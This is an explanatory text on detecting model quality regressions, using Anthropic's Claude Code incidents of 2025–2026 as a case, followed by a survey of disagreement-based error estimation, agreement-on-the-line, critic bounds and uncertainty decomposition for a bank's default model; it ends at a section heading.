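At first, the routing error affected far too few requests for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Suppose each task takes one request and every misrouted request fails. With the initial 0.8% of requests misrouted, a pass rate of 58% falls to 57.5%, and a test would need about 180,000 runs on each side of the comparison to detect the drop 80% of the time. With 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour, the pass rate falls to 48.7% and about 450 runs on each side are enough. A real programming task takes many requests, which increases the chance that one goes wrong, but Claude can often recover.

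The error was much worse for some users than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also varied by provider, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Two customers could therefore give conflicting but accurate accounts of the same model.

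Another reason the compiler fault was hard to reproduce was that the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. An older workaround hid the fault from December 2024 until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

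Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand, and tried the change on a small group of users. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so engineers often couldn't look at the answers people were complaining about. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

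Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, although the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform. It reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software, and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

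It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. This test needs no labels or quality estimates, because Thai text in an English answer is almost always a fault. Counting the ordinary requests that reached the million-token servers might have revealed the routing error just as directly. Such checks are far more sensitive than a pass rate, but someone has to think of the fault in advance.

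### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Three changes caused the second decline, which affected Claude Code and two related products. It did not affect the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on.

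| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose. The API was working normally, as Anthropic quickly confirmed, so the bank would have found nothing by testing an API endpoint with the methods of the previous section. A tracker that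 runs Claude Code itself had a better chance of detecting the problems.

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the first change, showing slightly lower intelligence at the new setting and much shorter waiting times for most tasks. The company decided the trade was worth it, but users disagreed. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company restored the old one. A test score doesn't measure whether users will accept a loss of quality in return for speed.

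The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep doing so for the rest of the session. The model continued to work but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug was missed by human and automated code review and by several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, whereas a benchmark usually starts a new session for each task and works through it without a break. Marginlab's tracker would probably have missed it for the same reason. Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more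 than a week to find the cause once it was looking for it.

Deleting the reasoning also stopped the service from reusing stored input from the previous turn, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A monitor on the share of requests that reuse stored input might have raised an alarm without scoring any answers.

Anthropic introduced the word limits with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. They capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100, unless a task needed more. Tests before the release missed the 3% drop mentioned earlier. Anthropic found it, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations.

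An outside tracker had almost no chance of detecting this drop in time. The instruction was in use for four days, or about 200 runs at 50 a day. With a pass rate of 58%, the standard error is 3.5 points even if the old rate is known exactly. If the 3% drop Anthropic reported means 3 percentage points, it is smaller than one standard error.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It will gradually release changes that might make the model less intelligent, after a longer trial period. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. The company also tested its automated code reviewer, running on Opus 4.7, on the faulty code from March. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

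Testing a prompt line by line, like testing every field of an application form, can produce false alarms. With 40 harmless lines and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, two lines on average will look harmful by chance. Anthropic can retest the suspicious lines on fresh tasks before removing them, which takes much less computation than running thousands of tasks for every line.

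## Why disagreement between models says something about their errors

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the bank runs a second default model alongside the first, and they disagree on 24 of this week's 200 applications. The two models have then made at least 24 errors between them, no matter which borrowers eventually default. In general, if e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and D is their disagreement rate,

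D ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Here the disagreement rate D is 12%, so at least one model has an error rate of 6% or more, but the bank can't tell which one. If it knew that the second model was wrong at most 2% of the time, it could conclude that the first was wrong at least 10% of the time.

Agreement carries no such guarantee, because both models may be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, an identity in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the exact relation. If b is the share of cases on which both models are wrong, then

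D = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

When D, the share of applications on which the two models disagree, is 12%, their average error rate is 6% if they are never both wrong, and 16% if they are both wrong on 10% of applications. The bank can measure D without labels, but it needs labels to measure b, the share on which both models are wrong.

Faulty records can make b large. In the bank's reference sample, 60% of applicants with a late payment default, and 10% of the others do. Suppose clerks had recorded 30% of the defaults as repaid loans. The records would show a default rate of only 42% among applicants with a late payment, so every model that learned the records well would predict repayment for everybody. The models would agree on every application and be wrong on 20% of them, compared with 16% for a model trained on correct records. Testing the models on further records wouldn't reveal the problem, because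 those records contain the same mistakes. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses this kind of lopsided recording error. It measures a model's errors against the best possible classifier, and shows that a majority vote is wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error.

The rate at which two models disagree also limits how far apart their error rates can be. When two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ only because of the cases on which they disagree. Suppose the bank wants to replace its model with a new version, and the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 applications. The new version's error rate on the 10,000 applications can be at most 3 percentage points higher than the old one's, and the bank needs only 300 labels to find the exact difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to build an anytime-valid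 test of whether an update raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The test compares the two versions only with each other, so it can't show whether both have got worse.

### Committees and ensembles

An early use of disagreement was to decide which cases were worth labelling. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains several learners on the same examples and then asks for the label of a case on which half of them say yes and half say no. In the simplest illustration, the learners have to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and after each guess they hear whether it was too high or too low. Each learner picks a number at random from the range that the replies so far allow, and the next guess is a number with half of these picks above it and half below. With a large committee, this guess lies near the middle of the range, so each reply roughly halves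 the range, and ten replies narrow it to about a thousandth. Guesses drawn at random between 0 and 1 soon fall mostly outside the range and add no information, so the error shrinks much more slowly.

Seung and colleagues assumed that one of the rules available to the learners was exactly right. The learners therefore disagreed only because they had seen too few examples, and more labels would eventually lead them to the correct rule. The bank can't make this assumption, because if its application form leaves out something important, all its models may converge on the same wrong answer.

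For numerical predictions, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact relation between disagreement and error. Suppose three models value a home at €200,000, €220,000 and €270,000, which gives an average of €230,000. Krogh and Vedelsby call the average squared distance from this value the ambiguity. In thousands of euros, it is

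(30² + 10² + 40²) / 3 = 867.

They show that

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − ambiguity.

If the home sells for €240,000, the models' squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, or 967 on average. The average valuation has a squared error of 10² = 100, which is 867 less. If the home sells for €300,000, the models' average squared error is 5,767 and the average valuation's is 4,900, again a difference of 867. The relation holds because the models' distances above and below their own average cancel out.

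A squared error can't be negative, so the models' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. The bank therefore knows before the home is sold that the three models' root-mean-square error on it is at least €29,000. If all three had said €230,000, the ambiguity would have been zero and the bank would have learned nothing about their error.

Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree, because if the individual errors stay the same, more disagreement makes the average more accurate. A monitor can't treat rising disagreement as a sign of improvement, though, because the individual errors may be rising too, and the amount of disagreement only sets a minimum for their average. In a small experiment, five networks learned a function that jumps between two values, and the places where they disagreed matched the places where they were wrong quite well.

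### When disagreement equals the error rate

Under these relations, two classifiers that each have a 20% error rate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40% of inputs. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that when two models of the same kind learn from separate datasets, their disagreement rate is usually close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks that learned from identical data and differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. The table shows averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 of the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

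| What differed between training runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Consider all the inputs on which 80% of training runs answer A and 20% answer B. Two runs chosen at random disagree with probability

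0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If A is the right answer for a share r of these inputs, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability

r × 0.2 + (1 − r) × 0.8.

| How often A is right | Disagreement rate | Error rate of a random run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The two rates are equal when A is right 80% of the time. The runs are then calibrated, meaning that the share of runs that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. If a share q of runs answer A and A is right with frequency q, both rates are 2q(1 − q). The rates are therefore equal in every such group of inputs, and so over the data as a whole. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two classes and show that a weaker form of calibration, averaged over the classes, is enough.

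The equality doesn't hold for a single input. In the example, the error rate on one input is 0.20 if A is right and 0.80 if A is wrong, but never 0.32. The equality also applies to the average run, not to a majority vote. In the calibrated group, a vote would always choose A and be wrong 20% of the time. If the bank's models are calibrated and it combines them by voting, their disagreement rate will overstate the vote's error rate.

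Perfect calibration is rare, but Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed their measure of calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this measure was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the ensembles of 100 networks, and the actual gap was between 0.01 and 0.03. The theory concerns averages over many runs, but disagreement between a single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate of error too. This surprised the researchers, since an ensemble of two is poorly calibrated.

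They also trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. When the networks had first been trained on the ImageNet photographs, disagreement stayed close to the error rate for most combinations of training and test pictures. It did not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

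### Calibration fails when it matters most

The proof allows the new data to differ from the training data, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this is circular. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. An ensemble that gives A a probability of 80% implies that a random run will be wrong 32% of the time, which is correct only if the 80% is. To check the 80% on new data, the bank needs labels, and with those it could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection.

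Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used new images from CIFAR-10 and images from CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse on both datasets, by all three measures, as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10. The equality is therefore least supported when disagreement is high, which is when the bank would most want an accurate error rate.

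In the same experiment, however, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between them became nearly constant. A rise in disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when the disagreement rate is a poor estimate of the error rate. Kirsch and Gal point out that calibration doesn't explain this pattern.

How well disagreement tracks error also depends on the kind of shift. Suppose 80% of the bank's training runs predict repayment for a certain group of applicants, and 80% of that group used to repay. After interest rates rise, only 60% repay. The applications look the same, so two randomly chosen runs still disagree 32% of the time, but the runs' average error rate has risen from 32% to 44%.

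### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach is to learn from the data how agreement relates to accuracy, instead of assuming that the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had found that for many shifts, a model's accuracy on new data is a nearly linear function of its accuracy on old data. The line becomes straighter after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows a line as well, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

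Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.

The bank can measure agreement without labels. It takes several networks, computes how often each pair agrees on old and on new cases, and fits a and b to the results. It then puts each network's known accuracy on old cases into the first equation.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the line fitted to the agreement between networks had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.645, so the method predicts a probit value of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19 in fog, or 88.3% accuracy. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

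They also developed a more accurate version, which needs at least three networks and uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others. The table compares its average error, in percentage points of accuracy, with those of two alternatives. One is the method of Garg and colleagues, which counts the cases on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on old data. The other takes the disagreement rate as the error rate.

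| Shift | Agreement-on-the-line | Confidence threshold | Disagreement as error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, CIFAR-10 classes (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| New photographs, ImageNet classes | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

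The method breaks down in the last two rows because neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. For the cancer images, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in the networks' accuracy on new data and 23% of the variation in their agreement. For the wildlife images, a network's average confidence predicted its accuracy slightly better than the method did, with an error of 4.5 points. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, the two lines became unreliable together, so a user could tell from the agreement alone that the estimate was doubtful.

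This check can miss concept drift, because concept drift can leave the agreement of every pair of models unchanged. The points then lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the method predicts that accuracy hasn't changed. In the bank's concept-drift example, it would predict an accuracy of 84%, when true accuracy had fallen to 72%.

The two lines seem to match only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tried logistic regression, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods. The accuracies of these models fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreement fell on a line with a different slope and intercept. A bank that predicts defaults with random forests would therefore get biased estimates of accuracy. Nobody had proved that the lines must coincide, even for neural networks.

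Baek and colleagues also tested the method on copies of a single network saved at intervals during its training, which avoids the need to train dozens of networks. The average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on the new ImageNet photographs, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, so the results may not apply to today's large language models. Several models fine-tuned from the same large one may give such similar answers that their agreement is not very informative.

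### Training a critic to disagree

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be far too optimistic about a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that existing methods usually overestimated accuracy, with larger overestimates when the true accuracy was lower. They therefore looked for an upper limit on the error rate.

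Their method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on new data. The disagreement discrepancy, Δ, is

Δ = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data.

If the critic's answers were all correct, disagreeing with the critic would be the same as being wrong, and Δ would be the exact rise in the deployed model's error rate. The bank doesn't know the correct answers, so it looks for a critic with as large a Δ as possible. If that Δ is at least as large as the one the correct answers would give, then

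new error rate ≤ old error rate + Δ of the critic + a margin for sampling error.

The bank's application form has only one field, so we can check every possible critic. After the launch of the phone app, the share of applicants with a late payment rises from 20% to 30%. A critic that disagrees with the model only about those applicants does so on 20% of old cases and 30% of new ones, so Δ is 10 points. For a critic that disagrees only about everyone else, Δ is −10 points, and for one that disagrees about everyone or no one, it is 0. The best critic is the first, which gives a limit of 16% + 10% = 26%, before the sampling margin. The table applies the same calculation to the other shifts in the bank's example.

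| Shift | Late payments in the new data | Limit | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (phone app) | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| Label shift (downturn) | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| More careful customers | 10% | 26% | 13% |
| Failed join | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| Concept drift (interest rates) | 20% | 16% | 28% |

The limit fails under concept drift because the inputs haven't changed, so every critic has a Δ of zero. The sampling margin is too small to make up for this when the samples are large. At 99% confidence, it is 10.7 points with 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases, and 3.4 points with 10,000 of each.

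With images, there are too many possible critics to try them all. If the critic could be any function, it could agree with the deployed network on every old image and disagree on every new one, and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which compute a weighted sum of the network's internal features or of its output scores. They train the critic on old images labelled with the network's answers. When there are only two classes, they label new images with the opposite of the network's answers. With more classes, they use a new loss function that penalises the critic for giving the network's answer on new images, because a critic could score well on earlier loss functions while still mostly agreeing with the network. They then measure Δ on images that were not used to train the critic.

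A linear critic is not guaranteed to find a Δ as large as that of the correct answers. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it usually will, because training pushes the critic to contradict the network as much as possible, while nobody chose the correct answers for that purpose. They acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from sampling error. The limit is therefore no safer than the assumption, but the bank can see from the theorem which assumption it has to defend.

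Tests of the method covered shifts from 11 image datasets, with limits meant to hold with 99% confidence. The table leaves out networks trained in a way that undermines the assumption.

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error rate | Shifts on which the true error rate was within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
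| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

The critic's limits are cautious but much less precise. The sampling margin accounts for part of the gap, because some shifts had as few as 68 test images. Without the margin, the critic that used output scores was off by 8.3 points on average, but its limit held for only 76% of shifts.

The table omits networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which teaches a network to represent old and new images similarly. This similarity makes it hard for a linear critic to agree with the network on the old images and disagree on the new ones, so Δ can be small even when the network makes many more mistakes on the new images. For these networks, the limit based on output scores held for only 75% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness from their assumption.

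A high limit doesn't show that a shift is harmful. In the bank's example, the limit rises to 26% when more careful customers apply, although the model's error rate falls. Nguyen and colleagues compare earlier disagreement methods and list none with a proven limit on false alarms from such benign shifts. They prove that their own monitor, published in 2025, detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from benign ones, under assumptions about both the shift and the correct labels.

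## How disagreement relates to uncertainty and to out-of-distribution detection

When two of the bank's models disagree about an applicant, the bank might conclude that the deployed model's answer is probably wrong, that the model lacks knowledge about such applicants, or that the application is unlike the training data. Researchers often use the same scores to detect all three, but any one can be true without the others.

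Of the applicants with a late payment, 60% default. The model predicts default for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the form doesn't show which of these applicants will repay. This uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and is called aleatoric. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

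| Case | Is the answer likely to be wrong? | Would more data like this help? | Is the input OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a late payment | 40% of the time | No | No |
| Home in a busy district where prices vary from street to street | Often | Yes | No |
| Typed digit, for a model trained on handwriting | Probably not | A little | Yes |
| Photograph of a dog, for a model that knows only cars and trucks | Always | Only with a new class | Yes |

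Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, constructed a numerical problem with a known true function, noise and training data density. They worked out which 20% of inputs an ideal score would flag for each of three purposes, and the three sets were largely different. To avoid errors of any kind, the score would flag a region where the outcomes were noisy. To avoid errors that a perfect model would not make, it would flag inputs where the model had learned the function badly. To find out-of-distribution inputs, it would flag a region with little training data.

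A harmful shift doesn't have to involve a lack of knowledge either. In the bank's concept-drift example, 75% of applicants with a clean record still repay after interest rates rise. A model retrained on the new labels would give more accurate probabilities, but its predictions and error rate would be the same.

### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how unsure a set of probabilities is:

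H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

It is zero when one answer has a probability of 100%. With two possible answers, it is highest at 50/50, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an ensemble has M members and p̄ is the average of their probabilities, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, and I is the mutual information, which measures how far the members' probabilities lie from their average:

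I = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) ln( pₘ(y) / p̄(y) ).

Suppose two ensembles both give an applicant a 50% chance of default, a prediction with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. In the first, one member predicts 90% and the other 10%. Each member's prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. In the second, both members predict 50%, so the mutual information is 0.

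| Members' probabilities of default | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard for choosing cases to label, deciding when a model should abstain, and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

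Mutual information also reflects differences that the disagreement rate misses. If the two members give default probabilities of 95% and 55%, both predict default, so they don't count as disagreeing, but their mutual information is 0.12.

### Deep ensembles and dropout

The most common way to obtain the members is to train a deep ensemble, a method Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The bank trains several copies of the same network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages their probabilities. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, five members did considerably better than one network, while going beyond ten added little. Training and running five members takes about five times as much computation as one.

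Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Normally all units are on when the network is in use, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep switching units off at random during use as well. The bank can then run the same application through the network 20 times and treat the 20 answers as an ensemble.

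The dropout answers all come from variations of one trained network, whereas separately trained networks can learn quite different solutions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles were best at detecting OOD images, and suggests dropout as an alternative that needs less compute.

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared existing methods for estimating uncertainty on classification tasks as the data moved away from the training set. Ovadia and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous comparison on that scale. Ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better than the other methods, and by 2022 researchers were calling them the de facto gold standard.

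### Scores for out-of-distribution inputs

The simplest OOD score, the maximum softmax probability, needs only one network. It is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, and a low value suggests that the input is unusual. If a network assigns 70% to cat, 20% to dog and 10% to truck, the score is 0.70.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each input. The bank records the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features usually vary within a class. For a new input with features f, the squared distance to the nearest class is

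d² = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that is 1 away from the class average on the first feature has a squared distance of 1²/1² = 1. An input only 0.5 away on the second has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.1² = 25, because that feature rarely varies that much.

Neither score measures whether the answer is right. A typed 7 may lie far from every handwritten 7 in the training data and still be easy to recognise. An applicant with a clean record who later defaults looks like thousands who repaid, so no OOD score will flag the application, even though the model wrongly predicts repayment.

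### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A bank that wants to know the error rate on a whole batch can use confidence differently. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which sets a threshold t on old labelled data so that

share of old cases with confidence above t = accuracy on old cases.

The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on those cases. In the experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

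Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 old X-rays. The bank sets the threshold so that the model's confidence is above it on 900 X-rays, which need not be the 900 it got right. In the first row of the table, 60 confident answers are wrong and 60 unconfident answers are right, so the two kinds of mismatch cancel out.

| 1,000 X-rays | Confident and wrong | Unconfident and right | Above the threshold | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
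|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 60 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Blurred | 53 | 120 | 800 | 80% | 87% |
| New scanner fault | 200 | 60 | 900 | 90% | 76% |

In general, the estimate exceeds the true accuracy by the share of confident wrong answers minus the share of unconfident right ones. For the blurred images, the error rates among confident and unconfident answers are the same as before, but the estimate is too low because more answers are unconfident. The scanner fault is more dangerous because it produces errors without lowering the model's confidence. The method also did badly on the cancer and wildlife images that Baek and colleagues tested. Like any method without labels, it misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

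### Does an ensemble add more than a larger model?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether the ensemble's advantage comes from disagreement. They replaced entropy with the measure U = 1 − Σ p(y)², for which

U of the average = average U of the members + variance between members.

For the members at 90/10 and 10/90, the ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.50 is the sum of the members' average uncertainty, 0.18, and the variance between their predictions, 0.32. If disagreement contained extra information about unusual inputs, the variance should be higher on shifted images than on normal ones even when the members' own uncertainty is the same on both.

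Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. The members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but among images with the same average uncertainty (U), the variance of their predictions was nearly the same on normal and shifted images. Disagreement rose on shifted images because each member was more uncertain, so their average uncertainty would have given much the same warning.

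In another experiment, a single larger network matched the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of an ensemble of four smaller networks, on both normal and new photographs. The larger network and the ensemble also improved on a single small network for much the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on normal photographs and 0.76 on new ones.

Finally, Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on normal data against accuracy on shifted data, as in the work on agreement-on-the-line. The ensembles fell on the same line as single networks, and so did dropout ensembles and ensembles of different architectures. An ensemble was more accurate on shifted data only to the extent that it was more accurate on normal data.

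One argument for ensembles is that, under the usual measures of how good predicted probabilities are, the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the members do on average (*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, 2025). A bank that trains one network may happen to get a poor one, and averaging reduces this risk. Abe and colleagues agree that ensembling is a reliable way to improve a network, and acknowledge that it isn't always easy to train a single network to match an ensemble.

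In a more recent benchmark, deep ensembles had a clearer advantage over a single network at detecting very unusual images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained networks on ImageNet and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty could separate ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures and from a collection of plant and animal photographs. This doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with a larger single network and used images closer to the training data. The single network in *probly* had the same architecture as the ensemble members, and a larger one might have closed the gap.

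### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between the members, not ignorance. Suppose a model knows nothing about an applicant, so that every probability of default from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible. We would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, but the decomposition gives

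0.69 = 0.50 + 0.19.

Mutual information is only 0.19 when the members' predicted probabilities of default are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about half as much as for the two members at 90/10 and 10/90. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the members are certain of default and the other half are certain of repayment. That ensemble seems to reflect more knowledge than the evenly spread one, because it in effect excludes every probability between 0 and 100%.

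The average entropy has a similar problem. When both members give an applicant a 50% chance of default, they may have learned from thousands of records that half of such applicants default, or they may have learned nothing and fallen back on an even split. The decomposition classes the uncertainty as purely aleatoric in both cases.

Wimmer and colleagues found related problems in trained networks. As they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell, although randomness in the labels shouldn't depend on the amount of training data. When they shrank MNIST digits to three by three pixels, an ensemble's accuracy dropped sharply while its mutual information stayed close to zero.

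Paplhám and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation based on regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the true probability of default is 90%, the expected loss is 0.693 for a prediction of 50% and 0.325 for a prediction of 90%. The regret from predicting 50% is therefore 0.368, which equals the mutual information of the ensemble with members at 90% and 10%. The regret is the same if the true probability is 10%.

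Mutual information is therefore the expected regret of using the average if one member is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. That is a strong assumption for a deep ensemble. If every member predicts 10% and the true probability is 60%, the mutual information is zero but the regret is large.

Statisticians disagree about whether the members of a deep ensemble can be treated as draws from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that describes how plausible each model is after seeing the data. Abe and colleagues advise against this, because in exact Bayesian calculations the variance was higher on unusual inputs even after they controlled for noise. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* agrees that even an infinitely large deep ensemble would not match the true posterior, but points out that methods with better theoretical guarantees don't outperform deep ensembles. *Deep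 Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do average exactly over a posterior if the data determine the prior, the starting belief about which weights are plausible. This justifies the averaging but doesn't ensure that the right model is among the members.

Researchers also dispute whether the two parts of the decomposition are really separate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated for most methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and presented this as evidence that the methods fail to separate them. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may also be correlated, for example because a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. They checked this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per image. Treating the spread of those labels as the truth,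 they found a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric and epistemic parts.

Estimates of uncertainty can be poor even when the true values are correlated. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance when the data were ambiguous. In the 2026 segmentation study, nearly all models gave epistemic estimates far smaller than their aleatoric ones, though the gap was smaller for ensembles.

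### Detectors that answer the wrong question

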